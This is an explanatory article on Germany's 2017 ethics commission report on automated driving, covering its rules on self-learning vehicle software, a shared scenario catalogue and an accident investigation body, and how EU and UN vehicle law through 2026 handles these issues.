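# Germany's 2017 ethics report on automated driving: self-learning systems, the scenario catalogue and an independent accident investigation body

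## What did the commission propose, and what force did its rules have?

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving was a panel of 14 experts whom Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016 to write ethical guidelines for self-driving vehicles. Its report, published on 20 June 2017, contains 20 rules followed by a longer account of its discussions. Several rules deal with crashes that a vehicle can no longer avoid, and others with data protection or the handover between driver and machine. Three proposals in the rules concern what a vehicle's software may learn on the road and how manufacturers and the state should learn from the vehicle's mistakes.

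In Rule 18, the commission allowed self-learning systems, meaning software that keeps changing itself while the vehicle is in use, only if they meet the safety requirements for functions relevant to vehicle control, such as steering and braking. It also proposed that a neutral body collect relevant driving scenarios in a central catalogue, which would be used to develop general standards and acceptance tests. In Rule 8, it proposed that an independent public agency, such as a federal bureau for investigating accidents with automated vehicles, systematically review the experience gained.

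The commission worded its limit on self-learning systems as a requirement: they "must not be deployed unless" they meet the condition. It only recommended the other two measures. The catalogue "would appear advisable" and the agency "would be desirable", and neither rule specifies who should set up the body or by when.

### Who wrote the rules

Alexander Dobrindt, head of the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure (BMVI), appointed the commission in July 2016, according to *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) by commission member Luetge. It first met on 30 September. The English edition of the commission's report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), gives its brief as "to develop the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving".

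Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court who teaches public law at Bonn, chaired the commission. Lawyers and philosophers made up about half of the panel. The rest included an auxiliary bishop, a specialist in technology assessment, the president of the motorists' club ADAC and the head of the federation of consumer organisations. Two members came from carmakers: Renata Jungo Brüngger, the member of Daimler's board of management responsible for integrity and legal affairs, and Ulrich Eichhorn, head of research and development at Volkswagen. The listed posts suggest that the panel had no professional accident investigator and no one from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), which approves vehicles.

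The two carmakers' influence is hard to trace because the published text attributes no position to any member. The rules move accountability towards manufacturers, but in section 1.6 of the discussion, the commission assures manufacturers that automated systems bring them no special liability risk, provided that they do everything reasonable to make the systems safe. The commission compared such systems to airbags. A death from an airbag that goes off wrongly remains a wrong, but the maker is not held responsible if it did everything that could reasonably be expected.

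The full commission met five times, rode in experimental vehicles from several manufacturers and heard outside experts in January 2017. Five working groups prepared the material:

- unavoidable harm, under the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf
- data, under Dirk Heckmann
- the interaction of human and machine, under Armin Grunwald
- the ethical context beyond road traffic, under Matthias Lutz-Bachmann
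- responsibility for software and infrastructure, under Henning Kagermann

Kagermann's Working Group 5 matters most for self-learning and the scenario catalogue. Its remit covered what the English edition calls "evolutionary systems"; the German word, *entwicklungsoffen*, is closer to "open to further development". Section 11 of the discussion, which covers both subjects, has nearly the same title as the group and is presumably its work. Kagermann was also president of acatech, the German academy of science and engineering. The section's diagram of connected traffic, which includes the catalogue, is adapted from a 2016 acatech study, and acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017) lists two other commission members, Manfred Broy and Grunwald, as members of the academy. The proposal for an investigation agency seems to have a different origin, since it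 appears in Rule 8, which is mainly about Hilgendorf's field, dilemma situations in which a vehicle must cause one of two harms that cannot be weighed against each other.

### Why Levels 4 and 5

The commission used the five-level automation scale of the German car industry association VDA. At Level 2 the human keeps full control and the systems assist. At Level 3, according to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, the vehicle handles all driving tasks in certain contexts and the driver steps in on request. The commission concentrated on Levels 4 and 5. At Level 4 the driver can hand over the complete driving task in use cases defined by road type, speed range and surrounding conditions. At Level 5 the vehicle drives itself on all roads, at all speeds and in all conditions.

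This focus explains much about the three proposals. A driver who is watching may catch a misread traffic sign or a missed pedestrian, but inside a Level 4 use case nobody has to watch, so the car acts on whatever the software has learned, even if it is wrong.

The English names for the levels are inconsistent. The German text, which the federal government reprinted in full with its response (Bundesregierung, 2017), uses *hochautomatisiert* for Level 3 and *vollautomatisiert* for Level 4. The translators mostly wrote "conditionally automated" and "highly automated" for these. In Rule 17, however, "highly automated" translates *hochautomatisiert* and so means Level 3, which makes sense because the rule is about handing control back to a driver. English accounts of German law often translate literally too, so "highly automated" can mean Level 3 in one text and Level 4 in another.

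Hardly any of this technology was on sale. The commission admitted that it was relying on assumptions that existing technology did not yet support, and it expected its judgements to prove too limited rather than too far-reaching. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to permit highly and fully automated functions, as Germany defines those terms, with a driver on board. In February 2020 the federal government told parliament that no vehicle model covered by that provision had yet been approved (Bundesregierung 2020).

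### The principles underneath

Under Rule 2, authorities may license an automated system only if it promises at least to reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Rule 3 adds that risks technology cannot remove do not rule out a system if the balance is positive. A system may therefore cause some accidents that a human driver would have avoided, as long as it prevents more harm than it adds.

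Rule 2 also gives the protection of people precedence over "all other utilitarian considerations". "Utilitarian" sounds more philosophical than the German *Nützlichkeitserwägungen*, which means considerations of usefulness. The rule means that saved time, comfort and commercial gain do not count against safety.

On the day of the commission's first meeting, Grunwald explained why an ethics commission should start from an overall balance. He wrote in *Automatisiertes Fahren*, a collection of expert comments from the Science Media Center, that ordinary traffic kills about 3,500 people a year in Germany, and that the ethical problem of the roads lies in those deaths and hardly in the borderline cases that fascinate the public.

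The test does not settle how much safer automated cars must be or who bears the remaining risk. In section 11.1 the commission wrote that automated functions must be statistically safer than human drivers. It asked how much safer society would want them to be and which methods would give reliable confidence in the figure, but answered neither question. (The acatech statement describes the systems as "consistently safer" than human drivers, which is more than Rule 2 demands.) As for the remaining risk, suppose automated cars halved total deaths but killed more cyclists than before. The balance would be positive. But in section 1.6 the commission thought programming vehicles to keep the number of victims low was defensible if it reduced the risk to every road user in equal measure, which is a much harder standard to meet.

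Hermann Winner, professor of automotive engineering at Darmstadt, had identified such a shift between groups of victims in the same collection of comments, and added that the facts needed to judge it would exist only after the vehicles were on the road. If he is right, a licence is partly a forecast that somebody has to check afterwards. Rule 3 makes the public sector responsible for guaranteeing the safety of the systems it admits to public roads, and says that driving systems need "official licensing and monitoring". The monitoring requirement matters for the catalogue and the agency because both would gather evidence after approval.

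Under Rule 10, accountability shifts from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators of the systems and to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. The commission wanted liability statutes and court practice to reflect this sufficiently. Section 11.1 still leaves some liability with the vehicle's keeper, the person who runs it and is usually its owner. It starts from the existing German system, in which the keeper or driver ultimately carries the risk of an accident and the manufacturer is liable for defective products, and adds suppliers, network operators, map providers and others to those who share liability. Some readers took Rule 10 to mean that the keeper would no longer be liable, and Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor*, a set of reactions to the finished report, summarised it that way.

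The amended Road Traffic Act took effect on 21 June 2017, one day after the report came out, according to Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance*. The law firm Gleiss Lutz said the Act kept the vehicle's keeper liable and doubled the maximum liability amounts. This helps victims get compensation but does not by itself shift the cost to the manufacturer. Raúl Rojas, a Berlin roboticist, said in the Science Media Center's collection that manufacturer liability still needed to be secured in law.

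Rule 11 gives manufacturers or operators a continuing duty to optimise their systems, observe those already delivered, and improve them where this is technically possible and reasonable. The commission derived this duty from ordinary product liability, so the rule describes existing law at least as much as it asks for anything new. Each manufacturer has to monitor its own vehicles, but Rule 11 does not oblige it to tell competitors or authorities what it finds. Two companies could therefore discover the same blind spot separately, each through an accident. A shared scenario catalogue and a public accident investigation agency would close that gap. Self-learning software makes the duty harder to fulfil because the system changes after delivery.

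### Short rules, long discussion

The 20 rules fill four pages of the English edition, and the discussion part, headed "Outcome of the discussions and unresolved issues", fills about seventeen. The discussion is often more specific than the rules and sometimes stricter. For example, Rule 11 refers only in general terms to improving systems after delivery, while section 11.2 suggests a check that would make an automated function unavailable if a critical software update is missing or an on-board system has failed. (The German text places this check before the start of the journey, but the translation omits this detail.) Rule 18 allows self-learning systems under certain conditions, whereas section 11.3 would have regulators keep them separate from safety-critical functions until there is enough certainty about their behaviour.

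Elsewhere in the discussion, the commission acknowledged questions it had not settled. The members reached no full consensus on whether a vehicle may be programmed to save the greater number when several people are already in immediate danger, and they asked for further study. They also declined to recommend whether the manufacturer or a neutral organisation should run the servers that receive vehicle data, and called that a matter for parliament.

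No rule settles which part of the report prevails. The government treated the 20 rules as the commission's result, and most later accounts do the same, so the milder version of the self-learning limit is better known.

### Advice, and what the government did with it

The commission had a ministerial brief to write non-binding guidelines, so a manufacturer broke no law by ignoring Rule 18. Under Rule 12, someone still had to derive practical programming guidance from the rules and have an independent body review it. Winner found that the report yielded hardly any concrete programming instructions, and thought other experts would have been better placed to handle Rules 15 to 20.

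The government responded quickly with an action plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The ministry sent the plan to parliament the next day. It takes up less than three pages of Bundestag paper 18/13500, which has the commission's report attached. In the plan, the government welcomed the commission's results and promised to carry out seven measures without delay.

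The government's plan adopted the three proposals to different degrees. On self-learning systems, it repeats that they must reliably meet high safety requirements for control-relevant functions and respect the ethical guidelines, but it omits the separation that section 11.3 had called for. The government made its firmest promise on the scenario catalogue, which it undertook to develop and hand to a neutral body "yet to be determined". In place of the proposed agency, the plan mentions only a "public institution" that would accompany further study of dilemma scenarios. The government promised to create the conditions for this institution, but the plan does not mention investigating accidents.

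The action plan was a statement of intent, which parliament received for information. In late 2019 or early 2020, members of the Green parliamentary group asked which laws, ordinances or other steps had resulted from it. On the catalogue and the dilemma scenarios, the federal government named no statute when it replied in February 2020, but said it had commissioned the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) to work on both and that the results would help decide whether the law needed changing.

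Some of the commission's rules did become binding through legislation. The last of the seven measures was a legal framework for programming vehicles in unavoidable accidents, and the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the draft of Germany's act on autonomous driving, contained one. Its section 1e adopts the principles of Rules 7 and 9 by requiring an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The KBA grants an operating permit only to vehicles that meet these and the other technical requirements, but the list of requirements has no counterpart to Rule 18's limit on self-learning. The act passed in July 2021. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, place it in the tradition of the commission's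 report but find it less detailed on unavoidable crashes. Lütge had sat on the commission.

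## When may a vehicle that keeps learning be allowed on the road?

Under Rule 18, a manufacturer may deploy self-learning software if it improves safety, meets the safety requirements for control-relevant functions and does not undermine the commission's other rules. In 2017 the commission thought that no such software could yet meet these conditions in uses where safety directly depended on the software. Vehicle law in late 2026 achieves a similar result by having authorities approve a particular version of the software and requiring the manufacturer to account for later versions.

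### The conditions in Rule 18

The English and German versions of the rule differ in their first sentence. The English edition of the report by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) has "Learning systems that are self-learning in vehicle operation". The German text that the Bundesregierung sent to parliament has an "and" that the English omits: *lernende und im Fahrzeugbetrieb selbstlernende Systeme*, or learning systems and systems that are self-learning in vehicle operation. Under the German wording, even an object detector that never changes after the sale must bring a safety gain, while the English wording applies this condition only to self-learning software. The rule's second sentence, which contains the other two conditions, covers only self-learning systems in both languages.

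The government's action plan is closer to the German wording because its safety requirement covers automated systems in general, "in particular" learning and self-learning ones. The plan also requires protection against manipulation of the vehicle's controls and forbids total surveillance of road users.

The commission did not say what baseline the safety gains should be measured against. If the baseline is a human driver, the condition repeats the positive balance of risks in Rule 2. If it is the same car with learning switched off, the manufacturer has to show that the learning itself prevents harm. The second reading better fits the words "if, and to the extent that", which suggest deciding function by function. But it would also exclude learning for comfort, and the one use the commission went on to suggest, a car that adapts to its driver's style, is mostly about comfort.

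The ethics commission also did not define "functions relevant to vehicle control". Steering and braking clearly qualify. Object detection is less clear, because it does not move the car itself, but the brakes respond to what it detects. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) now provides categories that could fill the gap. An "operational function" makes small real-time changes in steering, braking and acceleration, while a "tactical function" perceives the surroundings and plans and executes manoeuvres. Rule 18 has to include both to protect road users, because a car that fails to detect a cyclist will not brake for them.

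The last condition is that self-learning must not undermine the other rules (the German verb, *aushebeln*, is closer to "override"). Rule 5, for example, calls for defensive driving that spares weaker road users. A car that keeps learning might learn that other drivers give way when it pushes forward, and so push forward more often. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable crash. Even if programmers keep such a distinction out of their code, the car might later learn one from experience, and they would be unable to review it.

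In section 1.3 of the discussion, the commission imagined a fully automated car on a hillside road that must either drive over the cliff or hit children at play, and wrote that the programmer or "the self-learning machine" would have to decide. It was uneasy even about letting the programmer decide, because the programmer would be choosing for someone else, in advance and in the abstract. If the machine has taught itself what to do, no person has made the choice.

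### What section 11.3 adds

Section 11.3 distinguishes self-learning systems from learning systems, which developers train before release. Both were already in use in 2017. The commission cited object identification as an example of learning, and software that adapts the vehicle's dynamics to the driver as an example of self-learning.

The commission was troubled that a self-learning system continuously updates its knowledge base, so the knowledge bases of individual cars diverge more the longer they drive. It asked where regulators could permit such systems and who is accountable for them. In January 2017, Michael Decker of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had spoken to the commission about responsibility for evolving systems, but section 11.3 answers only the first question.

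The commission said regulators should require self-learning systems to be kept separate from safety-critical functions until it is sufficiently certain that they can judge situations correctly or comply with safety requirements. With the technology of 2017, this meant they could be used only for functions not directly relevant to safety. The commission suggested human-machine interaction, where the car could analyse a driver's driving style and adapt to it, but warned that the analysis would also produce data for unrelated purposes.

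The report's own example of a system already in use fits poorly with this line, since the way a car responds to the pedal or the wheel is hard to separate from control. One solution is to let the software choose only among settings that engineers have already tested. The wording is also loose where the section gives top priority to the physical integrity of the "users". Read literally, this excludes a pedestrian in front of the car, although Rule 2, which the section cites, protects people in general.

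Section 11.3 mostly applies Rule 18 to the technology of the day. Rule 18 already keeps a self-learning brake controller off the road if nobody can show that it meets the safety requirements, and in the German text the word *daher* ("therefore") presents the narrow list of permitted uses as a consequence. But section 11.3 is stricter in two ways. It would make separation a general legal requirement, while under Rule 18 a manufacturer could still argue for a single system. It also requires certainty about how the system judges situations, whereas a positive balance of risks allows misjudgements as long as total harm falls. A manufacturer with good accident statistics but no way to predict what its cars will learn next could argue that it satisfies Rule 18, but it would fail section 11.3.

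### Two cars and one cyclist

Suppose the KBA approves a car model that brakes when its software expects a cyclist to enter the lane, and the software keeps learning. Two identical cars leave the factory. Car A spends a year in Münster, where it passes thousands of cyclists who wobble near the kerb but stay there. Its software learns to wait for more evidence before braking. Car B spends the year on motorways, and its software hardly changes.

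Both cars later encounter the same cyclist, who falls into the lane 20 metres ahead. The figures are invented but realistic. Each car is travelling at 50 km/h and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs about 14 metres to stop. Car B brakes at once and stops with 6 metres to spare. Car A, which had learned a pattern that held for nearly every cyclist it had encountered, reacts 0.7 seconds later. It covers almost 10 metres in that time and hits the cyclist at about 25 km/h.

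Self-learning software first causes problems for type approval, in which an authority examines a sample and issues a certificate covering every vehicle of that type. The EU's 2026 requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, show how much depends on the sample. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance, the maximum speed (never above 30 km/h) and the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The tests include checking that the car stops for an object of that size behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. If the car revises its safety distance after a month of learning, the test result no longer applies to it. Outside valet parking, EU approval of driverless vehicles is limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year. Even within that limit, one certificate could cover 1,500 different systems if the software is self-learning.

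German law would limit the drift somewhat. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), an overview by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that a Level 4 vehicle may drive only in an operating area that the authorities have approved. Two shuttles on the same streets will learn from similar traffic, though not from the same incidents.

Recalls become harder as well. A manufacturer normally finds the affected cars by production date, part or software version. Cars A and B have the same production date, parts and original software, so the manufacturer would have to test what each car has learned. It could instead reset the whole fleet to the factory state, but that would also erase what the cars had learned correctly.

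An investigator could not reproduce the crash with a new car. The investigator would need car A's software as it was at the moment of impact, before the car learned anything further, and perhaps some record of the experiences that shaped it. The data that German law requires Level 3 cars to store include the car's position, the times when the system was active and any requests for the driver to take over. These data help to establish whether the human or the system was driving, but not why the system waited.

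The injured cyclist would still get compensation, because the keeper is liable without fault and a failure of the automation does not normally count as force majeure. The dispute would be between the keeper's insurer and the manufacturer, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages say that this relationship still needs clarification. The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides part of the answer missing from section 11.3. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and under it courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, among other circumstances, when they decide whether the product is defective. A manufacturer will therefore find it harder to argue that car A was faultless when it left the factory.

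### Learning in the fleet instead

A manufacturer can use car A's experience without letting car A change itself. The cars record difficult situations and send them to the manufacturer, which trains a new version of the software and tests it, including in scenarios where a cyclist falls. If the new version passes, every car receives it, so car B benefits from car A's year in Münster. In the commission's terms, this is still a learning system because the training is part of development, even if development never ends. It is also a natural way for the manufacturer to fulfil its continuing duty under Rule 11.

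Identical cars also produce better evidence. If 1,000 cars with the same software each drive 20,000 kilometres, the manufacturer has 20 million kilometres of data on one system. If each car has changed in its own way, the manufacturer has only 20,000 kilometres of data on each of 1,000 systems. Deaths on German roads occur less than once per 100 million kilometres, so even the pooled distance is too short to show whether the cars reduce deaths, and the separate distances are nearly useless for this.

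Central retraining also has drawbacks. Car A can't act on what it has encountered until the next release, and Rule 15 lets keepers and users decide whether their data leave the vehicle. A mistake in the new version also reaches the whole fleet at once, whereas a mistake that car A taught itself would stay in car A. In the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments negotiate common rules for vehicles, the European Commission has proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the forum's documents.

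The commission's line on self-learning systems guards against untested changes, so it is better to ask whether someone has tested a change before it affects the driving than whether the car is self-learning. A manufacturer that sent out a new version every night would have cars that changed almost as fast as self-learning ones. The important difference would be the test before each release, and that difference would nearly disappear if the manufacturer reduced the test to a formality. A car that adjusts its braking to worn tyres within limits that engineers have tested at both ends is self-learning by the wording of section 11.3, but it is hardly dangerous.

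### Frozen networks that nobody can fully explain

Much of the driving software of 2025 and 2026 uses end-to-end neural networks, in which one trained system turns camera images into a path or into steering and speed commands. An older design uses separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. Tesla, the best-known example of the end-to-end approach, trains its network in data centres and sends it to cars in numbered versions. Software of this kind is permitted because it learns during development and driving does not alter it.

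The commission knew of the method, since a figure next to its discussion of the scenario catalogue has a caption about building a knowledge base on critical driving functions "by end-to-end deep learning". The surrounding text does not explain the phrase or suggest that the commission saw the method as a problem for Rule 18.

Section 11.3 would in practice forbid an end-to-end network from learning in the vehicle, because almost every part of such a network contributes to the driving. The commission's remedy works only if engineers can separate the learning part from the safety-critical part. A manufacturer could add a second, fixed system that overrides the network when a collision is near. But the fixed system would have to detect a falling cyclist by itself, and if it could do so reliably, it would already be handling much of what makes driving difficult without learning in the vehicle.

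Memory makes it even harder to distinguish self-learning systems from frozen ones. A car could store the fact that a certain driveway is usually busy and slow down there, while its network stays exactly as the manufacturer released it. Most engineers would call that network frozen, but the car fits the commission's definition of self-learning because it has updated its knowledge base in operation.

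A more serious objection is that freezing a network does not make it understandable. The examiner knows that every car will behave like the sample, but may not know why the sample braked or which unusual scene would make it fail. Manufacturers already present vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, and approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how developers built them, according to the proposal for a working group in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. A speaker at the forum said that several UN regulations, including those on braking and steering, require a functional safety assessment, but that the UN has no framework for assessing AI within it, as GlobalAutoRegs records. The forum set up the group, whose main task is to produce a reference document with guiding questions and answers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group*. That document was still a draft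 in late August 2026, when the group was discussing a work schedule up to June 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it was never meant to deal with opacity by itself. Rule 2's positive balance of risks, Rule 3's licensing and monitoring, and Rule 11's duty to improve all cover frozen software, and in the German text, so does Rule 18's requirement of safety gains. Engineers can also run a frozen network through the same scene repeatedly, so they can reproduce a failure and check that a new version removes it, even if they never fully understand the cause.

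This reply is good for known failures but weaker for rare situations that nobody thought to test, where a frozen network will make the same mistake in every car until the manufacturer notices and releases a correction. None of the commission's 20 rules requires manufacturers to be able to explain why their software acted as it did. For the cars now on sale, that omission probably matters more than the limit on self-learning, which cars built in the usual way already meet.

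### What the law required in December 2026

UN Regulation 156, on software updates, has been in force since January 2021 and applies in EU type approval. It defines an update as a package that takes software to a new version, including changes to its configuration parameters. A manufacturer needs a certified management system for updates. Before each release, it has to assess whether the update affects anything an authority has approved, and if so, it may have to return to the authority. This process doesn't work for car A in the example above, because the car changed its braking without a package, version number or assessment.

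UN Regulation 157, in force since the same month, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. It relies on Regulation 156 for software updates. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, Mercedes-Benz and BMW had both obtained KBA approval for Level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them, citing high costs and low demand.

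EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the vehicles closest to those the ethics commission had in mind. It governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles for transport within a defined area, transport between fixed points, and automated parking. It is in force, and the European Commission amended it in March 2026 to allow valet parking systems in unlimited numbers. The amendment's recitals and articles do not mention learning in operation. Its new annex on valet parking requires a process for assessing planned changes to the conditions in which the system operates, which again assumes that a person plans the change before the car makes it.

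The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, includes systems that adapt after deployment in its definition of an AI system. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. This requirement applies to cars only indirectly. Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act, but Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. The recitals of the March 2026 amendment do not refer to the Act.

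The newest instrument is UN Regulation 185, on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the forum had adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The United Nations (2026) notified the underlying agreement's member states of Regulation 185 on 30 July, but the regulation counts as adopted only if no more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026. A parallel global technical regulation, for countries under a different agreement, takes effect through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Neither regulation covers driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so an end-to-end network that a human must supervise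 falls outside both.

Regulation 185 could in principle suit a learning car better than older rules do. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer could try to argue that its car stays safe whatever it learns, but the argument would have to cover every state the software might reach. That is close to the certainty that the commission found missing in 2017. It is also unsettled how large a change would require a new look at the approval. GlobalAutoRegs records that in May 2026 the drafting group still listed "system updates and thresholds" as further work.

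## What would the scenario catalogue contain, and who would keep it?

The catalogue would record real traffic situations that automated vehicles had misread or mishandled, whether or not they ended in a crash. Standards and acceptance tests based on these situations would let manufacturers benefit from each other's mistakes. The commission gave three different descriptions of the organisation that would run the catalogue. In 2017 the German government promised to hand the catalogue to a neutral body, but it does not appear to have named one since.

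### From a misreading to an acceptance test

In section 11.2, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving suggested filling the scenario catalogue with events in which a vehicle detects that it has misinterpreted its surroundings and automated driving ends as a result. For example, a car driving itself on a wet motorway might mistake the reflection of a truck's lights for another vehicle, then switch off its automated mode when its sensor readings contradict each other.

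The data go first to the manufacturer's server. The report's diagram of connected traffic shows this route for all vehicle data except messages that vehicles send directly to each other or to the roadside. The manufacturer identifies the error and forwards the situation to the catalogue, which grows as more real hazards come in. Under Rule 18, the collected scenarios help develop general standards and acceptance tests. One result might be a test in which every new automated car must follow a truck on a wet road at night. In the German text of section 11.2, the commission also wrote that the catalogue is meant for testing automated driving functions, but the English translation omits this.

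Switch-offs are easy to record, but recording only these would miss the worst errors. If the software overlooks a pedestrian completely, it detects no problem and the car drives on in automated mode. Switch-offs also suit Level 3 cars, which can hand control back to a driver, better than the Level 4 and 5 vehicles on which the commission concentrated. The commission offered this trigger only as one idea within a wider aim of analysing hazardous situations in which the vehicle perceives or behaves wrongly. To find errors like the overlooked pedestrian, a manufacturer would have to look for near misses and complaints as well as crashes.

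The commission did not specify what information an entry needs. For the wet motorway, an engineer would want the road layout, the vehicles' movements, the weather, the light, the software's interpretation of the scene, and a record of what was actually there. The last item is the hardest to get because the car's own sensors may have caused the error.

### Where the idea came from

Like the commission's diagram, the catalogue probably comes from Lemmer's 2016 acatech study, *Neue autoMobilität*, which described a process called "collaborative learning". Vehicles record risks and uncertainties while driving, experts evaluate them across many vehicles, and the lessons go back to every vehicle on the road. Near misses would be especially valuable. The observations would show which situations type approval has to cover and which scenarios testers should include, and would help engineers build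 better simulations.

An "accredited body" would run the platform used in this process. The study also called for a permanent monitoring unit in each vehicle, independent of its other systems. Such a unit might catch the overlooked pedestrian, but section 11.2 contains nothing like it.

Three members of the ethics commission had taken part in the study: Kagermann led its review, Broy belonged to the working group on infrastructure, and Hilgendorf sat on its advisory circle. Staff from Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Bosch also took part, and all five companies helped pay for it, as did the transport ministry. The study had therefore already linked manufacturers to members of the commission when the commission proposed the catalogue. But Lemmer noted that manufacturers and the state still had to agree on how the process should work, and the commission did not settle this either.

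### Who would run it

Rule 18 places the catalogue at a "neutral body". This seems to exclude a manufacturer, but it could mean a university, a foundation or a private testing company. The diagram assigns the catalogue's server to a "state-certified body", which could also be private. In section 11.2 the commission mentioned an "independent public institution", which could not be a private company, and referred to Rule 8, where it had proposed a federal agency to learn from accidents.

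The three descriptions are consistent if the commission had two organisations in mind. In the German text, manufacturers report errors to the catalogue, the catalogue stores the situations, and "these" should then be passed to the public institution. A certified company could run the database and the institution could receive its contents. It is just as possible that the members never compared the three passages. The commission did not decide who would pay, who could read the entries or who would turn them into standards.

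These questions matter because whoever holds the data can decide what others learn from it. The Green parliamentary group described a similar dispute in questions that the German government answered in February 2020. Several carmakers had developed NEVADA Share & Secure, a concept in which outsiders get vehicle data through an interface at the manufacturer. The association of TÜV vehicle inspection companies wanted neutral trustees to hold the data needed for public tasks such as market surveillance. Under the carmakers' model, the manufacturer would also control much of the evidence about its own errors.

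### Why pooling helps

In an invented example, the software of all five manufacturers in a market mishandles a rare situation that occurs once per 10 million kilometres. Each manufacturer's cars drive 5 million kilometres a year in automated mode. If these events occur independently and at a constant average rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number.

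| Who is looking | Distance | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manufacturer, in a field trial before release | 1 million km | 0.1 | 10% |
| One manufacturer, in a year of use | 5 million km | 0.5 | 39% |
| Two manufacturers that share reports | 10 million km | 1 | 63% |
| All five, sharing reports | 25 million km | 2.5 | 92% |

The field trial in the first row is at the upper end of the usual range in 2016, which Lemmer put at 100,000 to 1 million kilometres. A manufacturer would therefore probably release the software with the error in it.

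After release, a single manufacturer would wait two years on average for its first event, but the first event at any of the five would come after about five months on average. The chance that each of the five encounters the situation within the same year is only about 1%. So in most years at least one manufacturer would learn of the error and, without a catalogue, at least one other would keep selling cars that make it.

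The calculation assumes that all five systems share the weakness. In practice they use different sensors and software, and a reflection that causes camera errors may not affect a radar. If only two of the five systems had the weakness, pooling would raise the chance of discovery to 63%, not 92%. The other three manufacturers would still gain a test, although their cars would already pass it.

### Objections and replies

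Manufacturers have good reasons not to report. A report can prompt a recall or become evidence in a lawsuit, while competitors can learn from it without contributing anything. The commission described reporting only as "technologically desirable". If the five manufacturers recognised and reported only half of the events, the chance of an entry within a year would fall from 92% to 71%. Lemmer pointed to civil aviation as a model for collaborative learning, and aviation law also offers a way to address manufacturers' reluctance. EU law obliges pilots and airlines, among others, to report safety occurrences, and it restricts the use of their reports to assign blame. A similar law for cars could make reporting compulsory, as long as injured people remained free to prove their case with other evidence.

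Trade secrets are a more difficult problem. A recording of what the car perceived can reveal how good its sensors are and where its software fails. Keeping only the road, the movements and the weather could reduce this risk, and would still let the catalogue test for planning errors, such as braking too late for a car that cuts in. Testing for perception errors requires the original recordings or a very realistic reconstruction, because if a simulator gives the software a pedestrian's position, the software cannot repeat its failure to detect the pedestrian.

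Those recordings also contain the most personal data, including faces, number plates and places. Rule 15 gives vehicle keepers and users a choice, but nobody asks passers-by. In section 10.2, the commission called for legally sound ways to obtain any consent needed from people around the vehicle. It suggested that parliament could create a statutory basis for data relevant to vehicle control, and could even allow automated driving only in vehicles that exchange sufficiently pseudonymised data. Lemmer likewise thought that automated functions could generally work with anonymised or pseudonymised data, but warned that data mining can re-identify people in large datasets. Blurring faces may also make a recording unsuitable for testing whether software recognises people.

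One way to meet both objections is to publish the abstract description and keep the recording confidential. Manufacturers would submit their software to the organisation that runs the catalogue, which would test it against recordings that competitors never see. That organisation would hold confidential data from the whole industry, so its independence would matter far more than if it only published a list.

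Incompatible formats limit such tests. Engineers can describe roads and manoeuvres in common file formats, such as OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO from the standards organisation ASAM, and run the same scene in different simulators. Sensor recordings are harder to transfer, because a recording from one car's cameras shows the scene from their height and angle and is no use for testing a car that relies on lidar. For important cases, testers could rebuild the scene on a test track, where each car would use its own sensors.

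A list of errors also gives no error rate. Suppose the catalogue holds ten entries from manufacturer A, whose cars drove 50 million kilometres, and two from manufacturer B, whose cars drove 2 million. B has fewer entries, but its error rate is five times as high. To make rates comparable, manufacturers would also have to report the distance driven on each type of road. Designing a test for a known hazard doesn't require a rate, but a regulator needs one to decide which hazards matter most, or to judge whether a system meets the commission's condition of a positive balance of risks.

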